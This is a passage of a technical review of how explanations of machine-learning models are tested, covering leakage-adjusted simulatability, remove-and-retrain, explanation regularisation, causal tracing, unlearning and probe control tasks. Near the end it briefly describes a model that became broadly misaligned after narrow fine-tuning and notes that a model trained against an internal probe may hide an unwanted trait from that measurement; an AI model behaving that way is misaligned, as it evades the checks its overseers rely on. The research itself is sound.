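Written explanations are often meant to be read alongside a particular answer, so some tests show them to the student at test time. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for the resulting leakage, since an explanation can give away the answer. Their student, called a simulator, is a language model (T5) that predicts another model's output. During training, they randomly hid either the question or the explanation so that the simulator learned to work with each alone. They then tested it on every example with both, with the question alone and with the explanation alone.

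An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. Within the leaking and non-leaking groups, the researchers calculate how much adding the explanation to the question improves accuracy, and then average the two results:

LAS = ½ (gain in the non-leaking group + gain in the leaking group)

The groups have equal weight regardless of size. The table gives results for multiple-choice commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and for judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). The models differed in whether they produced explanations from the question alone or for a particular answer, and in whether they used one network or two for answering and explaining.

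| Source of explanations | CommonsenseQA, simulator accuracy | CommonsenseQA, LAS | SNLI, simulator accuracy | SNLI, LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| Shared network, question alone | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |
| Shared network, particular answer | 92.3% | −1.3 | 100.0% | 4.3 |
| Two networks, question alone | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
| Two networks, particular answer | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |

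On CommonsenseQA, the simulator was most accurate with explanations from the shared network that explained a particular answer, and more accurate than with human explanations. The adjusted score shows no benefit from the network's explanations, so the high accuracy apparently came from leaked answers and from questions that were easy to predict anyway.

The baseline has an advantage over the one used by Pruthi and colleagues because the same trained simulator makes predictions with and without the explanation. A general regularizing effect should improve both sets of predictions and largely cancel out when they are compared. But a simulator trained on explanations that often reveal the answer may learn to neglect the question, which would lower the baseline and exaggerate the gain.

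The adjustment is also fragile. About 97% of the human explanations for SNLI leak the answer, by the simulator's estimate. If 970 explanations leaked and 30 did not, one changed prediction would move the LAS by 1.7 points in the non-leaking group, but by only 0.05 in the leaking group. This helps explain why the best model's SNLI score of 6.7 has a margin of error of 4.5.

The two groups are also not cleanly separated. With three possible answers, a simulator given an empty explanation would guess correctly about a third of the time, and each correct guess would count as leakage. Pruthi and colleagues question whether averaging the groups solves the problem, and point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks.

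To check the automatic measure, three of the researchers took the simulator's role for 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated moderately with the model's (0.53), but how much each explanation helped them correlated more weakly with how much it helped the model (0.29). Crowdworkers' ratings did not track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, so asking people which explanations they prefer can reward leakage.

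### When a student cannot use a true explanation

A student may also fail to improve because it can't use a correct and relevant explanation. Hase and Bansal studied this with an artificial task. Each example is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on which of two numbers appears more often. The first two entries determine which pair to count. If a list begins "962, 1", the label depends on whether it contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation links 962 to this pair and to a second pair, which applies if the list begins "962, 2".

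A model trained on 5,000 examples with 500 such codes reached about 62% accuracy without explanations. When it could look up explanations from other training examples, accuracy exceeded 98%. Training on ten times as many examples without explanations raised accuracy only to 87%. The model never saw an example's own explanation, so that explanation could not directly leak the example's label.

Small changes to the setup removed most of the benefit of explanations. When the examples no longer contained the code, the model could not find the right explanations, and accuracy fell to 55%. When the explanation gave only the pair to be counted, which should have made the task easier, accuracy stayed at around 75%, apparently because the model could not infer what the two extra numbers meant. With only a few different codes, the model could learn the rule without explanations, so they added nothing.

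From these results, Hase and Bansal derive six conditions for explanations to help in this kind of system. An explanation must make some missing information easier to infer, apply to other examples, and be linked to those examples by a feature the model can compute. The model must also be able to interpret the explanation. The part of the system that finds explanations and the part that uses them must each work reasonably well before the other starts training.

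On three real language datasets, looking up human explanations changed accuracy by −0.35 to +0.63 points across nine comparisons, none significant. The researchers suggest that at least one condition was not met, but the experiments do not show which. A student test should therefore include a positive control, an explanation already known to help that student. Without one, a zero gain could mean either that the explanation contains no useful information or that the student can't use it.

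### Deleting features and retraining

Another way to test a feature attribution is to delete the pixels it highlights. If they matter, a model should do worse without them. The simplest version runs the original model on test images with those pixels deleted. But that model wasn't trained on images with missing pixels, so its accuracy may fall even if the deleted pixels didn't matter.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate the two causes. An attribution method ranked the pixels in every training and test image by importance. The researchers replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, then trained a new model from scratch on the altered images. They repeated the training five times for each method and level. Because the new model was trained on altered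 images, a fall in its accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information.

An image classifier scored 76.7% on ImageNet. With a random 90% of the pixels deleted, it scored 0.5%, but a model retrained on such images scored 63.5%. Most of the original model's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images.

Random deletion also serves as the placebo:

content effect = accuracy after random deletion − accuracy after deletion by the method

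The effect is positive if the method finds more informative pixels than chance. On three image collections, it was negative for three gradient-based methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Averaging each method over 15 noisy copies of an image did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random deletion.

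### The new model is not the one explained

ROAR takes explanations from one model but measures the accuracy of another. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a model chose one class over another, observes that the score therefore reflects the key features of the dataset more than the particular model. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on hospital tags, and an attribution method correctly highlights them. Once the tags are deleted, a new model can learn to use the lungs instead and may be just as accurate, in which case the faithful explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

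*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) weakens that argument with a counterexample. Each input is two coin flips, and the label always equals the first. If a model mistakenly relies on the second flip, a faithful explanation marks that flip. A new model trained with the second flip removed can still reach 100% accuracy from the first, so the explanation scores poorly. An "explanation" that always marks the first flip, without examining any model, would reduce the new model to guessing and get the best possible score. ROAR can therefore score an explanation higher for identifying the inputs that predict the label than for identifying the inputs the original model uses.

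Redundant features cause a related problem. If two parts of an image carry the same information, deleting one doesn't reduce a retrained model's accuracy, even if the original model used only that part. Hooker and colleagues reply that testing several levels of deletion should reveal a sharp drop in accuracy once every copy is deleted. Recursive ROAR deletes a small share of the features, retrains, calculates new attributions for the retrained model and repeats. Once the first copy is gone, the new model has to rely on the second, so a good attribution method should find it. But the later attributions explain the later models, so the result scores the attribution method in general and doesn't verify the explanation of the original model.

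### When the mask reveals the class

The pattern of deleted pixels, called the mask, can itself give away the answer. Consider an invented task with images of four pixels in a row, in which one pixel is white (1) and the rest are black (0). The class is "left" if the white pixel is in the left half and "right" if it is in the right half. A perfect attribution marks the white pixel, and ROAR replaces it with grey (0.5):

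| Class | Original | White pixel replaced with grey | White pixel replaced with a neighbour's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A retrained model can use the grey pixel's position to predict the class with 100% accuracy, so the perfect attribution seems worthless. Replacing the grey with a neighbouring pixel's value removes this information, and accuracy falls to 50%.

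*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already noted that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained model additional cues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured the problem. They express the outcome in terms of mutual information I, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

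I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask. The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third offsets the second to the extent that the altered image hides the mask. If every deleted pixel has the same conspicuous colour, the third term is close to zero and the score includes all of the mask's information.

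Rong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the masks, without any pixel values. With masks from some attribution methods, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a model trained on the full images.

This leakage also casts doubt on the random baseline. Masks from an attribution method often contain information about the class, which keeps the retrained model's accuracy high, whereas random masks contain none. Some of the methods that did worse than random deletion in the experiments by Hooker and colleagues may therefore have found important pixels but scored poorly because their masks leaked information about the class.

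Rong and colleagues propose an alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), that makes the mask harder to detect. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, counting direct neighbours twice as much as diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. They tested it by deleting pixels in opposite orders. If an attribution method is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most important pixels go first and slowly when the least important go first. When a fixed colour replaced the deleted pixels, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of eight methods (correlation −0.01). With ROAD's filling and retraining, the correlation rose to 0.61.

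The filled images look natural enough that retraining hardly changes the rankings. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of deletion. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time for one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Skipping retraining also means that the test measures the model that the attributions explain.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) takes another approach to unfamiliar images. It masks patches in the training images so that they resemble the altered test images. The masks depend on neither the attribution method nor the class, so they cannot leak the class. An evaluator can then delete patches one at a time and check whether the model's output changes most for those with the highest attribution scores. The explanations must come from the model trained this way, so they may not describe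 an ordinary model trained on complete images.

### Smooth masks score better

ROAR also favours some mask shapes over others, even when the mask contains no information about the model. Song and colleagues compared deleting random scattered pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same total area. They retrained a bird classifier on each:

| Share of pixels deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
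|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a model can reconstruct much of an image with scattered gaps but not the contents of a large hole. An attribution method that selects compact patches can therefore score better than scattered random deletion without identifying anything important to the model. This may account for some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

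To test for this bias, Song and colleagues blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and another smoothing method improved it in 74. ROAD scores improved in 78 and 76 comparisons, respectively. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of two smoother methods.

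Song and colleagues also found that a simple measure of smoothness explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. Smoothness may not cause all of this variation, because real objects are compact, so an accurate map of them will also be fairly smooth.

Scattered random pixels are therefore too weak a control. Shuffling the real masks among images of the same class would be better because it preserves the masks' typical shape. If the shuffled masks lower accuracy as much as the real ones, the score comes from general features of the masks. Training a model on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show how much information about the class they contain.

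### Current use

Both designs remain in use. Song and colleagues presented an updated version of their analysis at a 2026 interpretability workshop and listed a 2025 study of vision transformers among those that still rely on ROAR. They advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and suggest reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores, but they do not recommend abandoning the test. They also cite F-Fidelity, a 2025 framework for testing faithfulness more robustly.

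For language models, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* keeps the student design, but Mayne and colleagues test explanations without training a student. No weights change in their tests, so the score can't include a training effect. The predictor has to answer an altered question, so repeating the original answer is not always enough. Task information in an explanation can still raise the score, so they include a control that uses explanations from other models.

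## Testing whether the gain comes through what the explanation identifies

ROAR and similar tests score a retrained model, so they can't show why an explanation improved the original one. Some researchers examine the improved model instead. If marked words caused a gain in accuracy, the model should rely more on those words than before, and this extra reliance should account for the gain. If a method has correctly located a fact inside a model, changing the weights there should work better than changing the same number of weights elsewhere.

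For marked words, this is a small mediation analysis. In the simplest case,

effect through reliance = a × b

where a is the amount by which training raises reliance on the marked words, and b is the change in accuracy that each unit of reliance brings. Many papers measure only a, which is not enough, as the HINT experiments showed.

### Marked words in text classifiers

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) measured both quantities. They trained a language model on single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, adding a loss that penalised any difference between an attribution method's scores and the marked words. They tested it on more sentences from the same source and on four other collections: two of film reviews, one of Yelp reviews, and one of Amazon film and television reviews. Each condition had 15 training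 runs.

Ferreira and colleagues guided the models with three attribution methods. Top-layer attention uses only the attention weights in the model's last layer. Attention rollout combines the weights from all layers, and input × gradient also depends on the whole network. They then checked whether the models relied more on the marked words by applying other methods that had played no part in training, including DecompX.

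They measured agreement with the marked words as an AUC, the chance that a random marked word scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 50% means no relationship. They also trained "forced" models, in which the explanation loss was constrained to be close to its lowest achievable value. The last column shows the average of the published F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy, over the four other collections.

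| Guidance | AUC by the guided method, before and after | AUC by DecompX | F1, same source | F1, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Top-layer attention, forced | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
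| Attention rollout, forced | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Input × gradient, forced | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

With ordinary guidance, top-layer attention came to match the marked words well, but DecompX scores barely changed. A layer-by-layer analysis showed that only the last layer had changed. The model had apparently learned to attend to the right words there while still using other words in earlier layers, which the loss did not measure.

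Rollout guidance is even harder to reconcile with the usual account. It raised F1 on other sources almost as much as attention guidance did, but none of the six attribution scores changed by more than 1.4 points, so the gain did not come from a measurable increase in reliance on the marked words.

The forced models give a rough estimate of b. Forced rollout guidance raised the DecompX score by 23.8 points and lowered F1 on other sources by 2.0, or about 0.08 per point. Ordinary attention guidance raised the DecompX score by only 0.3, so if the relationship is linear, the effect through reliance should be a loss of about 0.02. F1 actually rose by 0.9. The score from another method, ALTI, rose more under attention guidance (from 59.0 to 64.5), but the same calculation with ALTI scores also predicts a loss, of about 0.4.

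The gain itself is uncertain. With attention guidance, only the improvement on Yelp is more than twice its standard error. Ferreira and colleagues note that much of the average gain comes from having fewer runs that generalize badly, as one would expect from regularization. Their main results don't include a model guided towards random words, which would have directly tested whether regularization explains the gain.

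The forced models did worse on other sources, but this doesn't show that relying on the marked words specifically harms generalization. Forced rollout guidance lowered F1 by 3.3 points on the original source, more than on the others, so the models became worse classifiers overall. This may be because the marked words leave out useful evidence, or because the two losses are hard to minimise together. The experiments also cover only sentiment classification with one pretrained model.

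### Gradient penalties in image classifiers

A penalty can also work as designed on the training examples and fail elsewhere. Heo and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which only horizontal position should determine the class. The penalty pushes the model's gradient in the vertical direction to zero at each training point. The boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but curved in between, so vertical position still affected predictions. The curve disappeared only when they added a strong penalty on large weights, which smooths the whole model.

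They prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a type of model whose smoothness depends on a length scale θ. Suppose the gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero at every training point. If that feature then shifts by δ, the model's output changes by at least an amount proportional to

δ × E[1/θ²]

The lower bound is small only if θ is typically large, which means the function is smooth everywhere. This kind of explanation may therefore work only with some general smoothing, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of regularization.

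The results on skin-cancer images are similarly ambiguous. About half of the harmless images in the dataset contain a coloured patch, so a model can treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Penalizing gradients on the patch raised accuracy on patch-free harmless images from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%. The model may have stopped using the patch, or just become more likely to answer "harmless". Training with randomly placed masks would help distinguish these possibilities.

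Heo and colleagues propose training the model to give the same answer when the irrelevant part of the image changes. They tested models on photographs of plant leaves after replacing the background with a uniform colour. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% with ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% when training included the most harmful background changes they could find. This test is also a reasonable mechanism check, because it changes the feature the model is supposed to ignore and measures the effect on its answers.

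### Poor masks and brightness masks

If a gain comes from guiding the model to the right regions, more accurate masks should produce a larger gain. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attribution to Action* that poor masks can lower accuracy. Their method, ALIGN, trains a small network to produce masks while it trains the classifier. In their first experiment, they blur the background of test images, and classifiers do better with ALIGN's masks than with those from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model. But these classifiers had already finished training, and ALIGN's masks come from a network trained to preserve what a classifier needs.

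A later experiment uses different masks during training. One version replaces ALIGN's masks with SAM's and another uses the brightness of each pixel as the mask. The brightness version is an unplanned placebo, since brightness says little about where the object is. Averaging the published accuracies over the eight datasets gives:

| Masks used in training | Average accuracy | Datasets on which it beat no guidance |
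|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 82.8% | – |
| SAM | 82.1% | 2 of 8 |
| Brightness | 82.4% | 4 of 8 |
| ALIGN | 84.2% | 6 of 8 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that SAM and brightness masks both improve on no guidance, but the average accuracies do not support this. Brightness masks beat SAM masks on six of the eight datasets, although SAM is designed to find objects. How closely the masks outline objects therefore does not explain the results well.

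Brightness masks reproduced none of ALIGN's 1.4-point gain, which suggests that the learned masks contribute something. However, ALIGN's masks change as the classifier learns, while the brightness masks stay fixed. Giving each image the current ALIGN mask of another image would keep the masks changing but no longer match them to their images. The comparison also covers only test data from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't show what produced ALIGN's results on new sources, where it had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 tests.

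### When the measure is also the training target

In these methods, the training loss often contains the same attribution score that researchers later use to check the mechanism. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, use such a measure openly. Their EPG score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside a box around the object:

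EPG = (positive attribution inside the box) / (all positive attribution)

They train models to raise EPG, report it as a result, and also use it on validation data to help choose which models to evaluate. A higher EPG on new images shows that the training generalizes, but not that the model now depends on the object. Ferreira and colleagues found that a model can satisfy this kind of training loss in its last layer alone.

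Rao and colleagues also report how well the attribution map overlaps with the box, using a different formula, but this relies on the same map and could be misleading for the same reason. Their test on bird photographs is more independent. In training, land birds always appear against land and water birds against water, but in the test either kind can appear against either background. They report that guidance improves generalization on this test, which a model could not achieve just by changing its attribution map. A random-box control would still be needed to show that the improvement came from the location of the boxes.

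An experiment by Heo and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a decoy in the other. The researchers measured the typical gradient on the decoy and the ratio of that gradient to the gradient on the digit. Both should be close to zero.

| Training method | Gradient on the decoy | Decoy gradient relative to digit gradient |
|---|---|---|
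| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
| Training on changed decoys | 6.7 | 0.05 |

The penalized model looks almost 3,000 times better on the measure that the penalty directly lowers, but five times worse on the relative measure, because the penalty also suppressed the gradient on the digit. The two methods had similar accuracy on the worst-recognised digit (46.2% and 47.6%), and combining them raised it to 95.0%.

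A mechanism check is more convincing if it uses a measure that was not part of training. Using a different attribution method helps, but two methods can miss the same things. It is usually better to change the part of the input that the explanation marks and record the effect on the output, if training did not use the same changes.

### Causal tracing and edits to facts

For language models, the mechanism in question is often a location. Each layer of a typical language model has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each word separately and that many researchers believe stores facts. Causal tracing, described earlier, looks for that location. Hase and colleagues express the effect of restoring a group of layers as a fraction of the probability that the added noise removed:

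tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer. For the Space Needle prompt, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

The researchers took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J got right and edited each one at nine layers with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the maximum possible rise. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in these scores that each factor explains.

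| Information used to predict edit success | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Which layer was edited | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the edited layer was known, tracing results added almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit would work. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13).

A ceiling effect partly explains this. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it explained at most another 3.2%.

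Tracing helped most when the edit closely resembled it, by training the model to give the correct answer even when the subject was noisy. Tracing explained about 3% more of the variation in that experiment, compared with about 1.5% more in the others.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override information from others. On this view, tracing may correctly show where information is present during normal use without showing where an edit would work best. They tested models of up to 6 billion weights on short English statements and warn that larger models may behave differently.

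### Replies and later tests of tracing

Tracing might also predict edit success poorly because its results are unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but a measure that varies this much for one fact would correlate weakly with edit success even if location mattered. Averaging the tracing results over several wordings would test whether instability explains the poor predictions.

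Tracing can seem to predict editing success better when results are averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the average tracing effect and average editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who tested whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts. Tracing could identify layers that are good for editing in general without showing where any particular fact is stored.

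The practical benefit can also be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the layers chosen by tracing with always editing the last three. In Gemma 3, edits succeeded 95.2% of the time with tracing and 94.8% with the last three layers. On finer tests, tracing raised the score for carrying edits over to related questions from 70.9 to 75.0, but lowered the score for keeping unrelated answers the same, from 19.8 to 17.4. The comparison didn't include randomly chosen layers, so it shows only how tracing compares with one simple rule.

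In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) accept the criticism of causal tracing but reject the conclusion that knowing a fact's location is unhelpful. They argue that tracing tends to find the parts of a model that prepare an answer for output, while the fact itself remains in earlier layers. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers on each layer's activity and chose the layers where the sport became much easier to predict. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers.

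The chosen parts, the parts selected by tracing and a random selection all had the same number of weights. The researchers also trained the whole model, all the MLPs or a random set of MLPs to test whether any MLPs would work. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, edits located by tracing often did no better than training the whole model. Edits in the fact-lookup layers held up better when the researchers asked the question in multiple-choice form, or retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half.

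Guo and colleagues and Hase and colleagues may have reached different results partly because they defined success differently. Editing almost any layer can change the answer to the original prompt, but removing the fact so that it doesn't reappear is a stricter test, and passing it may depend more on where the edit is made.

### Unlearning at located and random weights

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. Many first look for the weights that store the knowledge, then change only those. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on facts about fictional authors. Each method selected 10% of the value vectors, the parts of an MLP that contribute information to the layer's output. A random 10% served as the placebo. The score combines forgetting and retention throughout unlearning,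 and higher is better.

| Value vectors changed | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Chosen by activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Chosen by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection did best on both models. The locating methods might have been inaccurate, so Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew the right location. They taught each model the authors' facts while allowing only a chosen 10% of its value vectors to change. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or another random 10%. With four unlearning methods, two models and five seeds, the true and random locations each gave the better average score in four of the eight comparisons, and every p-value was above 0.3.

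With five runs per condition, these tests can't rule out a modest advantage for the true location. But the average scores never differed by more than 0.007, and neither location consistently scored higher. Knowing exactly where the facts were seems to have done little to improve this score.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion from a similar set-up. They trained OLMo models on invented personal details, such as email addresses, and let training on each group of people's details change only that group's own 5% of the eligible weights. They then checked whether unlearning methods changed the right weights, again using an AUC. The best existing method scored 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, even though the model's outputs suggested it had forgotten the details well.

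They also tested an "oracle", which was allowed to change only the correct weights. Its AUC of 0.915 follows from how they built it, so it is not a finding. In a more informative test, they fine-tuned each model on other people's details and then tried up to 200 times to extract each forgotten email address. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses, but for numerical details, such as phone numbers, it was no more resistant than the best existing method.

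Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust. However, the oracle also used a different unlearning objective from the methods they compared it with, so its advantage could come from the objective or from changing fewer weights. They did not apply the same objective to an equally large random set of weights, which would control for both. Lee and colleagues ran that control but did not test whether further training could recover the forgotten facts. Combining the two experiments would show whether lasting removal depends on which weights are changed.

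Two other studies find that changing located parts of a model works better than changing random ones. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) removed hazardous knowledge by changing a few located modules, which worked better than changing random sets of the same size. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removed knowledge about particular people from a model that accepts images. Changing the MLPs with the largest causal effects removed much of this knowledge while preserving other knowledge. Changing MLPs ranked in the middle removed too little, and changing the lowest-ranked or random layers removed it only by also destroying what the model should have kept.

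The same study found a strong tracing peak in the attention layers, but updating those layers barely removed anything. The researchers had also analysed where the knowledge was stored and how much the parts for different people overlapped. Relying on tracing alone could have led them to the wrong component.

These results are easier to reconcile if the general location matters more than the exact one. A random set of modules can differ from the located set in depth and type, and some layers are better places to intervene regardless of the fact involved. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, both the true and the random value vectors were drawn from the whole model, so they were spread similarly across layers. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer mattered far more than where the individual fact was located.

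*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) offers a possible mechanism from image classification. Researchers made a model forget one class of image by changing the weights that seemed most important, a random set of weights, or all the weights. The three methods had statistically equivalent effects on the model's internal representation of the class. The unlearning gradients were already concentrated in the late layers, so each method mostly changed the same part of the network. A random control for a located edit should therefore match the edit's layers and component types as well as its size, as Huang's layer-matched sets of attention heads did.

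### Fine-tuning guided by internal features

Researchers also use findings about a model's internal activity to guide fine-tuning. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using attention heads thought to encode truthfulness. An earlier method trains a simple classifier (a probe) on each of the 1,024 heads in the language model Alpaca-7B and selects the 16 that best distinguish true from false answers. It then shifts the activity of those heads toward true answers.

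With this shift, the selected heads worked far better than 16 random sets of heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). However, the method calculates the shift from the same activity it uses to select the heads, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor shift. This weakens the comparison as a placebo test, because the random heads may have done worse because their shifts were poor rather than because they were the wrong heads.

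To test this, Wang and Veitch used fine-tuning to find the best edit for each set of heads. The optimised edit at the selected heads was about as effective as fine-tuning across all the heads, but optimised edits at random heads were often just as effective. They then optimised edits for 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these were as effective, although none had an accurate probe. At that rate, edits would work at about 200 of the 1,024 heads, so a successful edit at one head is little evidence of where truthfulness is encoded.

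The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probability the model assigns to fixed answers, not by the text it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, but they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of location either.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. In this method, researchers identify directions in the model's activity that correspond to unwanted concepts and remove them by projection throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. Casademunt and colleagues report that this reduced harmful responses tenfold in a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

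Removing any direction also restricts what the model can learn, so the control should remove the same number of random directions from the same layers. The random directions should account for a similar share of the model's activity as the identified ones, because removing directions the model hardly uses is too weak a control. Comparing the method with plain fine-tuning, stopped at the same performance on the intended task, would show whether the method reduced harmful responses or just slowed learning.

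Rewards based on internal features, such as those of Bhalla and colleagues, need similar controls. Because they make an internal measurement the training target, a lower score for an unwanted concept may mean that the model has lost the trait, or that it expresses the trait through activity the score misses, much as the text classifiers changed little besides their last layer. Researchers can check by training a new probe on the finished model and testing the model's behaviour on prompts not used in the reward. They could also reward a second model for suppressing an unrelated feature that is active about as often, to measure how much of any improvement comes from the added reward term alone.

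## When the explaining tool is itself trained

A new probe can check whether fine-tuning removed a concept, but probes, like several other tools for explaining language models, are themselves trained. Such a tool can score well by learning the task, or the usual style of the answers, while using little information from the model under study. The controls below take something away from the tool, such as the real labels or its access to the model, and test whether the score falls.

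### Random labels for probes

If a probe can predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity, the activity contains information about that property. But a powerful probe can also succeed by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same probes on these labels. The labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe has to learn them word by word. The measure is

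selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

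All four probes do equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. The most popular way to restrain probes was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It didn't help, but using a much smaller hidden layer did.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change a conclusion about the model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is often enough to guess its part of speech.

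Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to how control tasks assign labels. It points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in a control task, so the best strategy for that task is pure memorisation.

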